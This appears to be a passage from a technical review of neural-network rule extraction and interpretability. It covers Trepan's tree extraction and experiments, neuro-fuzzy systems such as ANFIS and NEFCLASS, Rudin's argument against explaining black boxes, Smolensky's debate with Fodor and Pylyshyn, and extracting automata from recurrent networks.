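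Trepan then tries to improve the test by adding conditions. For example, it can change "2 of {x1, x2}" to "2 of {x1, x2, x3}" or "3 of {x1, x2, x3}". The thesis version keeps the best two candidates at each stage, because a search that starts only from "x1 is on" would never find "2 of {not x1, not x2, not x3}". It also rejects additions that don't significantly change how the test divides the cases, and afterwards removes any unnecessary conditions.

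Trepan makes a node a leaf when there is high statistical confidence that the network gives nearly all the cases there the same answer. The published experiments required 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases would get that answer. By the formula in Craven's thesis, 52 cases are enough if they all get the same answer, though an exact calculation gives 59. This is a sensible way to keep a tree small, but a leaf can hide the network's behaviour on a rare group, such as patients with a condition that affects one person in 500.

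Trepan also stops when the tree reaches a size limit, so the order in which it expands the nodes matters. It chooses the node n with the highest value of

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that reach the node, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already gives the network's answer. The product is the share of all cases that the tree gets wrong at that node. If 60% of cases reach one node and the tree matches the network on 95% of them, f is 0.03. If only 10% reach another but the tree matches the network on 60% of those, f is 0.04, so Trepan expands the second node first.

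The computation needed to learn a tree grows much more slowly with the number of inputs than a search through all possible rules does. Craven calculated that the work of expanding a node grows at worst with the cube of the number of inputs. Going from 30 inputs to 60 would therefore multiply that work by at most about eight, while the number of possible conjunctive rules would rise from 3³⁰ to 3⁶⁰.

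### The published experiment

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four problems. The first was to diagnose heart disease in 303 patients from 13 features. The second was to recognise promoters in a set of 468 examples, which was larger and more complex than the set of 106 that Towell and Shavlik had used. The third was to find the parts of DNA that code for proteins, with 64 features and 20,000 examples. The fourth was to predict the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 15 issues. Craven and Shavlik left out a vote on physicians' fees to make this problem harder.

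They used tenfold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. (For protein coding they used four parts.) The networks had up to 40 hidden units in a single layer, and the size limit for Trepan's trees was 15 tests. For comparison, they also trained C4.5 and ID2-of-3, a tree learner with m-of-n tests, directly on the data. These are the results on the test cases:

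| Problem | Trepan fidelity | Trepan accuracy | Network accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 81.8% | 84.5% | 74.6% | 71.0% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.6% | 83.5% | 84.4% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 90.9% | 90.3% |
| Voting | 95.9% | 90.8% | 92.2% | 87.8% | 89.2% |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than the other trees on all four problems, and the differences were statistically significant except on promoters. Trepan closed about 80% of the accuracy gap between C4.5 and the network on heart disease, about half on promoters and voting, and just under 30% on protein coding. The m-of-n tests alone can't explain Trepan's higher accuracy, since ID2-of-3 also used them and did worse than C4.5 on two of the problems.

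Fidelity was lowest on promoters, where the tree matched the correct answers slightly more often than it matched the network's, so it can't have reproduced all of the network's mistakes.

The trees were also small. The table gives the average number of tests in each tree, and the total number of conditions in those tests:

| Problem | Trepan tests | Trepan conditions | ID2-of-3 tests | ID2-of-3 conditions | C4.5 tests | C4.5 conditions |
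|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 11.8 | 20.8 | 15.7 | 48.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 9.2 | 23.8 | 12.6 | 47.5 | 11.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 10.0 | 36.0 | 66.0 | 455.3 | 155.0 | 155.0 |
| Voting | 11.2 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 77.3 | 20.1 | 20.1 |

Trepan always had the fewest tests, but C4.5 had fewer conditions on three of the four problems, though only slightly fewer on voting.

Craven says he chose problems on which networks did better than tree learners. The experiment therefore shows how much of a network's advantage a tree can keep, but not how often networks have that advantage.

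In his thesis, Craven repeated the comparison with more made-up cases and a limit of 31 tests. Trepan's fidelity rose on all four problems, to between 89.1% and 96.8%. He added NETtalk, the pronunciation problem, where an improved version of ID2-of-3 was significantly more accurate than Trepan, at 85.3% against 83.9%. He attributed the difference largely to the size limit. Trepan's NETtalk trees averaged about 26 tests, compared with 137 for the improved ID2-of-3.

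### Two networks built by other people

Craven also applied Trepan to two networks whose builders had not planned to extract anything from them, which makes this a fairer test than most in the field.

Weigend and colleagues had trained the first network to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. It started with 69 inputs, such as interest rates and stock indices, and used 20 of them after pruning. The network predicted the size of the next day's change, but Craven used Trepan only to describe when the network predicted a rise or a fall.

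Trepan's tree had five tests, compared with 103 in C4.5's tree. On the 216 test days, the network predicted the direction correctly 61.6% of the time, Trepan's tree 60.6% and C4.5's tree 52.8%. C4.5's tree did no better than predicting that the rate would move the same way as the day before. The network was right on only two more days than Trepan's tree, and with so few test days, none of the differences was significant at the 5% level.

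Fidelity was only about 80%, so the tree and the network disagreed on roughly 43 days. Most of the agreement came from the tree's first test, and further tests added little. But when Craven calculated what a trader would have earned by following each model, the tree's profits stayed close to the network's throughout the period. His explanation was that most of the network's predictions were close to zero, where a tiny difference can turn a predicted rise into a predicted fall. The tree missed many of these small changes of direction but matched the network better when the network predicted a large move. The profits fit this explanation, but they are indirect evidence because they also depend on how the exchange rate moved.

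The second network gave him a more direct check. Crites and Barto had trained it to control the elevators in a simulated ten-storey building by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward or, in this case, reduce a penalty based on the squares of the passengers' waiting times. After 60,000 simulated hours of training, the network outperformed the best hand-designed control methods. It estimated the long-term value of stopping at the next floor and of continuing past it, and chose the action with the higher value.

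Craven recorded 16,623 of the network's decisions during 30 simulated hours when all the passengers were travelling down. Trepan used these to produce a tree with four tests. In new downward traffic, the tree made the same choice as the network about 89% of the time. They agreed slightly more often, 91% and 92% of the time, in two kinds of traffic that included passengers going up, although Trepan had been given no examples of either.

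Most of the disagreements between the tree and the network came when the network's values for the two actions were almost equal. When one action's value was clearly higher, the tree nearly always chose that action too. Craven suggested adding a third answer, "either", for the close decisions.

These results would be more convincing if Craven had reported how often the network chose to stop. Four of the tree's five leaves are labeled "continue", and if the network continued 85% of the time, for example, a tree with no tests that always chose to continue would have a fidelity of 85%. He also did not report how long passengers would wait if the tree controlled the elevators. A few bad choices might lengthen waits a great deal, or the tree might do as well as the network.

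### Removing one component at a time

Craven tested which parts of Trepan were useful by removing or replacing them one at a time. He compared fidelity as the trees grew to 31 tests, using the four original problems, NETtalk, and records of faults in local telephone lines.

| Change to Trepan | Effect on fidelity |
|---|---|
| Use only single-condition tests | Lower for the same number of tests on most problems |
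| Estimate the distribution of inputs once for the whole tree | Almost none |
| Draw inputs uniformly from all possible values | Considerably lower on heart disease, NETtalk and telephone faults |
| Use no made-up cases | Lower on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters; little change on protein coding and voting; higher on telephone faults |
| Grow the tree one whole level at a time | Almost none |

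The m-of-n tests made the most difference on promoters, where a tree with one such test had higher fidelity than much larger trees with single-condition tests. This comparison somewhat favors m-of-n tests, since one of them may contain a dozen conditions. Expanding the node with the highest f(n) first had little effect on fidelity. Its main benefit was that a user could stop growing the tree at any size, rather than choosing between 15 tests and 31.

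Learning from queries was the main idea behind Trepan, so the results for made-up cases are the most important. The extra cases helped on three of the six problems. Craven thought they made little difference on protein coding because the training sets were already large. With 20,000 examples, Trepan hardly needed made-up cases near the top of the tree. On the telephone problem, the extra cases made the trees worse.

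### When the queries are unrealistic

The telephone records described 2,686 faults by 23 features. For this problem, Craven extracted trees from ensembles that each combined the predictions of 20 networks. An ensemble had nearly 11,000 weights and biases on average. The trees had a fidelity of 89.3% with made-up cases and more than 95% without them.

Craven's explanation was that many of the telephone features depend on one another, while Trepan draws each one separately. He could not publish a telephone tree because the data were proprietary, but an invented medical example shows the problem. Suppose half of all patients are men and 4% of patients are pregnant. If a program draws sex and pregnancy separately, half of the pregnant patients it generates will be men. The network will still classify them, but its answers will mean little because it was never trained on patients like them. Trepan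 may then use some of its limited number of tests to describe how the network classifies such patients.

The thesis version tries to reduce this problem by re-estimating the distributions at individual nodes. At a node reached only by pregnant patients, for example, it can estimate them from the real patients there, all of whom are women, so it no longer generates pregnant men. But this corrects only for features that the tree has already tested. Trepan also needs enough real cases at the node to show that the distribution there is different. Otherwise, it keeps the estimate from higher in the tree. On Craven's six problems, this refinement made almost no difference.

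Artificial cases can also greatly outnumber real ones. Each telephone training set contained fewer than 2,500 real faults, so more than three-quarters of the 10,000 cases at the top of the tree were artificial. At a node that only 100 real faults reached, 99% of the cases would be artificial, and the choice of test would depend almost entirely on whether they were realistic.

Craven accepted that drawing inputs uniformly was reasonable for somebody who wanted the tree to be equally faithful to the network everywhere. An engineer certifying a network might prefer this, to learn how it behaves on unusual inputs. But if the tree has a fixed number of tests, the more it uses on unlikely cases, the fewer it has for ordinary ones. Trepan also can't prove that the tree is right about the unusual cases, whereas VIA can sometimes prove that a rule is right.

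Unrealistic queries also make it harder to give a theoretical guarantee. Some results in learning theory show how many examples a program needs to learn certain kinds of tree to a given accuracy, but they assume the examples come from the same distribution as the cases the tree will later classify. Craven pointed out that examples drawn from Trepan's estimates do not meet this condition. He measured fidelity on real cases he had withheld from Trepan, which is how he found the problem with the telephone trees.

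He suggested, as one remedy, using real cases that nobody has labelled. Since the network supplies the labels, Trepan needs only the inputs, and these are often plentiful. Biologists have large amounts of uncharacterised DNA sequence, and a robot can record its sensor readings all day. Real cases also already contain the right dependencies between inputs. There may still be too few of them deep in the tree, because if only one case in 1,000 reaches a node, it takes a million cases to get 1,000 examples there.

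Craven also proposed generating cases from a better model of the inputs. He suggested a Bayesian network, which represents how the probability of each feature depends on certain others, so that a specialist could build in the known dependencies between telephone measurements. Trepan would then need another algorithm to draw cases that also satisfied the tests leading to a node. Craven left this for future work, so the thesis does not show whether it would have worked better on the telephone problem than using the real cases alone.

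## Networks built to be readable: neuro-fuzzy systems

A tree from Trepan is a second model that agrees with the network only most of the time. Some researchers wanted to avoid the second model by building the network out of rules, so that its parts would have a meaning before training and keep it afterwards. Their best-known designs in the 1990s were neuro-fuzzy systems, which tune graded if-then rules with methods borrowed from neural networks. Nauck, who developed several of them, describes them as a way to induce fuzzy systems from data.

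### Fuzzy sets and fuzzy rules

A condition in a fuzzy rule can hold to a degree, whereas the conditions in the rules so far either hold or don't. The idea goes back to Lotfi Zadeh, who introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. An ordinary set such as "numbers greater than 6" has a sharp boundary, but a fuzzy set has a membership function that gives every value a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Jang and Sun (1995), in *Neuro-Fuzzy Modeling and Control*, use the example of an "appropriate number of courses" for a student to take in a semester. The number four belongs to this set completely, three belongs to degree 0.8, six to degree 0.5 and eight to degree 0.1.

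These degrees describe how well a word fits, not how probable something is. If 28°C is "hot" to degree 0.7, the temperature itself is not in doubt. The choice of curve is subjective, as Jang and Sun point out, and two people may draw very different curves for "cold". A fuzzy rule is therefore readable only to someone who has in mind roughly the curve the system uses.

Designers usually pick a standard shape with a few adjustable numbers. One is the bell function,

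1 / (1 + |(x − c)/a|²ᵇ)

where c sets the centre, a the width and b the steepness of the sides.

A typical fuzzy rule is "if the speed is high then apply the brake a little". When a rule has several conditions, the system multiplies the degrees to which they are true, or takes the smallest, to get the rule's firing strength. In the 1970s Mamdani used such rules, which he got from experienced operators, to control a steam engine and its boiler. The rules' conclusions were fuzzy too, so the program had to turn "a little" into a definite number. Takagi, Sugeno and Kang later ended each rule with an ordinary equation, such as z = px + qy + r. This is quicker to compute and easier to fit to data, but it replaces a phrase an operator would recognise with the three numbers p, q and r.

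### How ANFIS computes and learns

Jang's ANFIS (1993), short for adaptive-network-based fuzzy inference system, arranges rules of the Takagi–Sugeno–Kang kind as a network with five layers. Suppose that a controller sets the speed of a fan with two rules:

- If the temperature is low and the humidity is medium, set the fan to 10.
- If the temperature is high and the humidity is medium, set the fan to 20.

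(Here the equations are just constants.) At the moment, the temperature is low to degree 0.8 and high to degree 0.2, and the humidity is medium to degree 0.5. The layers then work as follows:

1. The first layer computes the membership degrees: 0.8 and 0.5 for the first rule, 0.2 and 0.5 for the second.
2. The second multiplies them, which gives firing strengths of 0.4 and 0.1.
3. The third divides each strength by their total of 0.5, so the first rule gets a share of 0.8 and the second a share of 0.2.
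4. The fourth multiplies each share by the rule's conclusion: 0.8 × 10 = 8 and 0.2 × 20 = 4.
5. The fifth adds the results, and the fan runs at 12.

An operator wondering why the fan is at 12 can see that the first rule had four-fifths of the influence. As with MYCIN, the rules on the screen are the ones that produced the answer, so their faithfulness is not in question.

Some designers skipped the division in the third layer to save time. The fan would then run at 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 6, although both rules have outputs of at least 10. Jang and Sun warned that this shortcut could make the labels meaningless unless the firing strengths add up to nearly 1.

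ANFIS learns in two alternating stages. It first holds the membership functions fixed, which makes the output a weighted sum of the numbers in the conclusions. Least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, can then find the best values for those numbers directly. In the second stage, ANFIS holds the conclusions fixed and uses backpropagation to adjust the centres, widths and slopes of the membership functions slightly. Jang and Sun found that learning would take ten times as long without the least-squares stage.

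One test of ANFIS was a standard forecasting problem, predicting a chaotic series six steps ahead from four earlier values. With two labels per input, the system had 16 rules. Its error on 500 new points, as a fraction of the series' standard deviation, was 0.007, compared with 0.02 for an ordinary backpropagation network. ANFIS also had fewer adjustable parameters, 104 against about 540. The backpropagation result came from another researcher's earlier paper, so the comparison wasn't strictly controlled, but it suggests that a network made of rules can be very accurate.

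It is weaker evidence that such a network is readable. Of the 104 numbers, 80 are in the rules' conclusions, each of which is an equation with four coefficients and a constant. A reader would have to blend up to 16 of these equations to work out a single prediction.

Jang and Sun said neuro-fuzzy systems had another advantage because they could start from an expert's rules, which neural networks could not take in directly. But Towell and Shavlik had already put such rules into a neural network with KBANN, so the advantage was smaller than Jang and Sun suggested.

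### What training does to the labels

The case for readable networks depends on the labels keeping their meaning during training. The clearest warning that they might not came from a dispute about a mathematical result. *Functional equivalence between radial basis function networks and fuzzy inference systems* (Jang and Sun, 1993) showed that some fuzzy systems compute exactly the same function as a radial basis function network, in which each hidden unit responds most strongly to inputs near its centre.

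The result requires one hidden unit per rule and a constant as each rule's conclusion. The membership functions within a rule must be Gaussian (bell curves of the kind statisticians use) with the same width, and the system must multiply their degrees. Finally, the network and the fuzzy system must combine their outputs in the same way. The equivalence then follows from a property of exponentials:

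exp(−(x − a)²/σ²) × exp(−(y − b)²/σ²) = exp(−[(x − a)² + (y − b)²]/σ²)

The left side is the firing strength of the rule "if x is near a and y is near b". The right side is the activation of a hidden unit with its centre at (a, b).

Andersen, Lotfi and Westphal (1998), in *Comments on "Functional Equivalence Between Radial Basis Function Networks and Fuzzy Inference Systems"*, pointed out that the equivalence can fail when the network learns. They took a fuzzy system with two inputs, two labels for each and four rules, so each label appeared in two rules. The matching network has four hidden units with their centres at the corners of a rectangle. Training moves each centre separately, so they generally stop forming a rectangle. Translating the network back into rules takes eight membership functions instead of four. If one of the original labels was "hot", the system now has two definitions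 of "hot" for the same input.

Andersen and colleagues proposed keeping the centres on a grid during training, with shared widths along each grid line. Jang replied that the 1993 paper covered only how the two systems calculate an output, not how they are trained. He added that each rule could have its own membership functions from the start. That keeps the two systems equivalent, but "hot" in one rule may then not mean the same as "hot" in another, which Andersen and colleagues thought people would find confusing.

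ANFIS with shared labels cannot end up with two versions of "hot", but its labels can still drift. Consider two systems, each with one input on a scale from 0 to 100 and two rules, one for "low" and one for "high". Both use Gaussian membership functions and have the same conclusions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of "low" | 20 | 47 |
| Centre of "high" | 80 | 53 |
| σ² | 1,600 | 160 |
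| Degree to which 20 is "low" | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Degree to which 20 is "high" | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| Share of the "low" rule when the input is 20 | 90% | 90% |

The two systems give identical outputs because the output depends only on the ratio of the two degrees, which is the same in both systems for any input. But a person can read only System A, because in System B "low" and "high" nearly coincide and 20 hardly counts as low. Training that only reduces the error does not favor A over B, so readability has to come from something else, such as a limit on how far the labels may move.

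### Fewer rules and protected labels

A system may also have too many rules to read, even if every label makes sense. Jang and Sun noted that a full grid with two labels on each of 10 inputs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, a number they called prohibitively large. With three labels, such as low, medium and high, it has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules, which would take about 164 hours to read at ten seconds each.

A full grid of the inputs lets the rules share a small vocabulary, but it needs thousands of rules. One way to use fewer regions is to split the inputs with a tree, but this takes more membership functions for each input, and those usually don't correspond to plain words like "small" and "big". Another is to place rules only where cases are likely to occur, but each rule then has its own definitions of such words. Jang's reply to Andersen and colleagues relied on this second method, so it has the same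 drawback.

NEFCLASS, by Nauck and Kruse, tries to keep the fuzzy labels and drop most of the possible rules. Nauck describes it in *Software* as a model that learns classification rules and suitable fuzzy sets from training data. For each training case, it picks the label that best fits each input and creates a rule with that combination of labels if it doesn't already have one. With 1,000 training cases, it can therefore create at most 1,000 of the 59,049 possible rules, and it keeps only the best of those. Each rule's conclusion is a class rather than an equation.

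NEFCLASS then adjusts the fuzzy sets within limits. All the rules that use "low" for an input share one membership function, so a change to it affects all of them. The user can also require neighbouring labels to stay in order and keep a certain overlap, which would rule out System B. The program can prune inputs and rules that contribute little.

Nauck and Kruse accepted that restricting a system to make it readable usually makes it less accurate, and NEFCLASS did worse than the extraction methods on the credit records that Baesens and colleagues used. NEFCLASS also depends on sensible starting labels. *Automatically Determine Initial Fuzzy Partitions for Neuro-Fuzzy Classifiers* notes that learning may fail altogether if these are badly chosen, and proposes an algorithm that chooses them from the data. This helps users who don't know which labels to start with. But a boundary that suits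 the data may not be where a doctor would put the line between normal and high blood pressure, and then the rule will mislead the doctor even though it uses familiar words.

### Translating an ordinary network into fuzzy rules

In 1997, Benitez, Castro and Requena argued that ordinary feedforward networks should no longer count as black boxes, because a certain class of them is exactly equivalent to a class of fuzzy rule systems. A network needs no special training to be translated into rules, and a network with one output gives one rule per hidden unit.

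It relies on a new way of combining conditions. A hidden unit adds up its inputs before it applies the logistic function, so the translation needs an operation on degrees that has the same effect as addition on the sums. For degrees p and q, that operation is

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Two degrees of 0.8 combine to give about 0.94, and a degree of 0.5 changes nothing. This is more like adding up independent pieces of evidence. It differs from "and", for which multiplication would give 0.64, and from the usual fuzzy "or", for which the corresponding formula gives 0.96.

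This gives a reader only limited help with the five-input unit from earlier, which has weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9. When only x1 and x2 are on, x1 supports "yes" to degree 0.998 and x2 to degree 0.982, while the bias, treated as one more condition, supports it only to degree 0.0001. Together these give 0.73, exactly the unit's activation. But it is very hard to tell from the three degrees whether the result will be above or below 0.5, and the easiest way to find out is to convert them back into 6, 4 and −9 and add. The m-of-n rule, "yes if x1 is on and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5} hold", doesn't give the exact activation but makes the decision obvious.

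The translation has perfect fidelity but improves comprehensibility very little. A network with 30 inputs and 10 hidden units becomes 10 rules with 30 conditions each. Every condition stands for one of the original weights, so all of Craven's reasons for finding weights hard to read still apply.

Benitez and colleagues were right that the network's behaviour can be written as rules without losing anything, and this fairly answers anyone who thinks networks and rules are different in kind. But it does little to help a doctor who wants to know what a network has learned. If a network is unreadable, a fuzzy system that simply restates its weights is unreadable too, whatever its rules look like.

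### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for readable models in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*. She said a separate explanation cannot match a black box perfectly, because a perfect match would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about it 10% of the time, and the person relying on it can't tell when. She concluded that people should use models they can read for decisions about bail, medical treatment or loans.

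Rudin's argument relies heavily on her claim that readable models are generally not much less accurate than others, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age and previous convictions. Her main example was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to assess whether defendants will reoffend. A list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anybody with more than three. She also argued that if many different models fit a dataset about equally well, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. The later, readable pneumonia model fits this view.

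Rudin argues against using extracted rules to explain a network that still makes the decisions, but her argument doesn't rule out extraction as a way to produce a readable model. A lender that kept Neurorule's rules and discarded the network would be doing what she recommends, and Trepan's results suggest that training a network may even be a useful step towards a readable model.

One objection is that many problems don't come with meaningful features. A single pixel in an X-ray means nothing to a radiologist, so a short list of rules about pixels would be inaccurate and useless. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, but a person may not be able to check these comparisons as easily as a rule about age. Rudin acknowledged that readable models can also take more work to build. The neuro-fuzzy systems also show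 that a model in a readable format can still be misleading. System B has only two rules and uses ordinary words, but anyone who took its labels literally would misunderstand it.

Newer comparisons on tables of meaningful features mostly support her claim about accuracy. Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model, the family to which the readable pneumonia model belongs, with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. However, Hollmann and colleagues reported in the same year that TabPFN, a large network trained in advance on artificial tables, clearly beat carefully tuned tree ensembles on datasets of up to 10,000 cases. Those ensembles had been among the strongest black boxes for this kind of data, so a readable model that matches them may still be less accurate than the newest networks.

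## Whether distributed knowledge can be stated as rules

The fuzzy translation by Benitez, Castro and Requena matches a network exactly but is about as hard to read as the weights. Most of the rules and trees that people can read match a network only approximately. Some researchers thought the deeper reason was that a network's knowledge does not consist of the kind of pieces that rules are made of.

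The best-known statement of this view is Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). Connectionism uses neural networks as models of the mind, so Smolensky was writing about how people think rather than about loans or diagnoses. But if he was right, anyone who extracts rules from a network with distributed representations should expect the rules only to approximate the network, however good the method.

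### Smolensky's argument

Smolensky distinguished a network's state, which is the list of its units' activations at a given moment, from its knowledge, which is the set of weights that determines how those activations change. He described each weight as a soft constraint. A positive weight from one unit to another means roughly "if the first is active, the second should be too", but other weights can always override it. Unlike an if-then rule, then, a single weight supports no conclusion unless one knows all the others.

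He then claimed that the units do not match the concepts we have words for. One of his examples was a network that Rumelhart and McClelland had trained to put English verbs into the past tense. People describe the task with words such as "go" and "went", but the network's units stood for features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". The network represented "go" in distributed form, as a large pattern of activity over such features.

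The most important point for rule extraction is that units affect one another by a simple, exact formula, but patterns do not. An analyst has to work out the effect of one pattern on another from the units, usually only approximately. Smolensky noted that patterns do obey the same kind of laws as units if every unit's activation is just a weighted sum. This is not true when units use the logistic function. Suppose two patterns each add 3 to the total of a unit with a bias of −5. Either pattern alone gives an activation of 0.12, but together they give 0.73, about three times the sum of their separate effects.

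Smolensky concluded that a description in terms of concepts cannot generally be complete, formal and precise all at once. It can leave out part of the processing, as Rumelhart and colleagues did when they identified the nationality unit in their family-tree network. It can also be informal, or imprecise, like a tree from Trepan that agrees with the network it describes 94% of the time. He compared such descriptions to Newton's mechanics, which works well for everyday objects but is less accurate than quantum mechanics.

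These were hypotheses, and Smolensky wrote that he was formulating the connectionist approach rather than arguing for its scientific merit. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism*, McCarthy (1987) called the idea that symbols are not enough to explain intuition worth exploring, although he was a founder of the logic-based approach to artificial intelligence. The hypothesis about units is not true of every network. The nationality unit matched a concept, and the inputs of a medical network are usually concepts, such as age or asthma.

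Smolensky illustrates an approximate rule with a network that he and Riley built to answer questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages when a resistance increases. If a question has one right answer and the network has unlimited time, it always finds that answer, as though it had been programmed with Ohm's law. If the question contains contradictory information, the network satisfies as many of the circuit laws as it can and violates the rest. Someone who tested the network only on well-posed questions could extract Ohm's law with perfect fidelity on those questions and still wrongly predict its answers to contradictory ones.

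Smolensky still argued that rules in words are the right form for knowledge that people need to share, because anyone can look them up, different people can check whether a conclusion follows, and a beginner can apply them. He thought the science of language should consist of laws stated in words as far as possible, even if a speaker's knowledge of English is a set of connection strengths. Doctors, lenders and certifiers want rules for much the same reasons.

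He even worked on extracting rules himself. With Clayton McMillan and Michael Mozer, he developed RuleNet, a network that learns to transform strings of letters. Baron describes a typical rule for it: if the string has A in first place and G in third, output the third letter, then the second, then B. This turns AEG into GEB. During training, a step called projection repeatedly forces the weights into a form that corresponds to a legal rule. With projection, the researchers recovered exactly as many rules as they had used to generate the strings, and RuleNet did better on new strings than an ordinary network. This is consistent with the 1988 argument, because projection stops the network from developing the kind of knowledge that Smolensky thought rules could only approximate. (Alexander and Mozer's weight templates, by contrast, look for rules only after training.)

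### Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, defended the view that thinking is the manipulation of symbols. Their main argument concerns systematicity, the fact that some mental abilities come in groups. Anybody who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". If thoughts are built from symbols, one would expect this, because both thoughts use the same parts combined in the same way. But one could train a network to handle the first sentence and not the second, so the mind's being a network would not explain why people have both abilities.

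This leaves connectionists with a dilemma. A network with no symbols inside it does not explain systematic thought, while a network that has them is only a way of building a symbolic machine out of units and weights, just as a computer is a way of running a program on transistors. Smolensky agreed that it would be "a genuine defeat" for the research he was describing if networks turned out merely to implement symbolic programs.

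Smolensky replied that the argument applies only to networks in which each unit stands for a whole concept, because a distributed pattern can have parts. Pylyshyn had suggested finding these parts by subtracting a network's pattern for "cup without coffee" from its pattern for "cup with coffee". Smolensky pointed out that this leaves features such as a hot brown liquid with curved sides, which describe coffee as it appears in a cup. Starting from "can with coffee" or "tree with coffee" would give a different result. The resulting patterns are similar enough for the network to process them in similar ways, but no single pattern is the symbol for coffee.

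Smolensky's reply shows that distributed patterns can have something like parts, but not why a network that understands "John loves Mary" would have to understand "Mary loves John". He acknowledged that many difficult problems remained.

If Fodor and Pylyshyn were right, a network that reasoned systematically would contain exact symbolic rules that could be found. But their argument has little bearing on most of the networks in the extraction experiments. A network that diagnoses heart disease from 13 features does not have to recombine parts into new structures, so it could work without symbols.

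### Two ways to be faithful

A description is faithful to a network's behaviour if it gives the same answers as the network, and fidelity measures this agreement. The description is faithful to the network's process if its parts also correspond to what the network does to reach those answers.

The m-of-n rule, the three conjunctive rules and a table of all 32 input combinations give exactly the same answers as the five-input unit described earlier, but they differ in how closely they resemble its computation. The unit adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. The m-of-n rule is fairly close to this because it also involves counting. The conjunctive rules require three separate checks, and the table requires looking up an answer.

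These descriptions leave out how the unit would behave if its weights changed. If somebody lowers the weight on x1 from 6 to 5, the unit will require all three of the other conditions instead of any two. Someone could predict this from the weights but not from the rules alone, even though the rules were right about every input to the original unit.

Smolensky wrote that complete and precise descriptions are generally not tractable at the level of concepts, and he was describing the processor as well as its answers. His thesis allows for exact rules, because a network with finitely many possible inputs always has an exact list of them, even if the list is enormous. The thesis would be wrong about a particular network if somebody found a short list of rules that matched all of the network's behaviour, or showed that its internal states correspond to the steps of a symbolic procedure.

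For many purposes only a network's behaviour matters. A lender needs to know which applicants the network refuses, and an engineer with a proof that covers every possible input does not need an account of the hidden units. But people who have tested only some inputs have to guess how the network will handle the rest, and they will guess better if they understand how it works.

### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

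Recurrent networks are a harder test of the thesis. In a recurrent network, the hidden units' activations at one step are among the inputs at the next, so the network can process a string one symbol at a time and retain some information about earlier symbols. Because a string can be any length, the network's behavior cannot be stated by listing every possible input with its output.

Researchers tried to describe these networks with finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, and each symbol it reads determines its next state. It accepts a string if it ends in a state designated as accepting. The languages that finite automata can recognise are called regular. Researchers commonly tested the networks on seven small grammars that Tomita published in 1982, each defining a regular language of 0s and 1s. One language contains only strings of 1s, and another contains every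 string without three 0s in a row.

Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, reviews the methods. The earliest, by Giles, Omlin and colleagues, was still the most widely used when he wrote. It works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With N hidden units this gives qᴺ cells, though the network normally visits only a few of them.
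2. Start from the network's initial state and feed it every possible symbol. Record which cell each symbol leads to.
3. Do the same from each new cell, using the first activations that reached the cell to represent all of it. Stop when no symbol leads to a new cell.
4. Treat the cells as the states of an automaton, and merge any that make no difference to which strings it accepts.
5. Begin with q = 2 and increase it until the automaton classifies all the training strings correctly.

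Giles and colleagues found that the extracted automata sometimes classified new strings better than the networks they came from. Alquezar and Sanfeliu, who used a different extraction method on a variety of regular grammars, reported that their automata did significantly better than the networks on average.

An invented network with one hidden unit shows how this can happen. Its task is to accept strings that contain only 1s. At each step its new activation is

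f(5s + 10z − 2.9)

where f is the logistic function, s is the old activation, and z is 1 if the symbol is a 0 and otherwise 0. The activation starts at 0, and the network accepts a string if it finishes below 0.5.

When the network reads a 0, its activation rises to 0.999. If it then reads only 1s, the activation should stay high, but it falls to 0.89, 0.83, 0.77, 0.72, 0.67, 0.61, 0.54 and 0.45. After the eighth 1, the activation is too low to register the earlier 0, so the network wrongly accepts the string. It makes no mistakes on strings of up to eight symbols, so somebody who trained and tested it only on those would think it was perfect.

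| Intervals | Cells visited | States after merging | Answer for a 0 followed by eight 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Reject (correct) |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | Reject (correct) |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | Accept (same as the network) |

With two intervals, the method finds a high cell and a low cell. It tries a 1 from the high cell only once. The activation falls from 0.999 to 0.89, which is still in the high cell, so the method records that the network stays there. The slow decline doesn't appear in the resulting automaton, which is exactly the one for the intended language and is correct for strings of any length. Because this automaton classifies all the short training strings correctly, the method stops before reaching 20 intervals.

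The automaton is more accurate than the network because it is not entirely faithful to it. As with MofN's rules for DNA, this is an advantage unless the reader is looking for the network's mistakes. Jacobsson found no studies of recurrent networks that had tested fidelity separately from accuracy. He noted that the two are hard to distinguish when a network is nearly always right, as most of the networks studied were. The good results are therefore much stronger evidence that extraction can recover a simple grammar than that it describes what a network does.

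Omlin, Giles and Miller suggested comparing the automata from several values of q. If the automata are all equivalent after merging, the network has probably learned to generalise. The check is useful, but the invented network would pass it at 2, 4 and 10 intervals.

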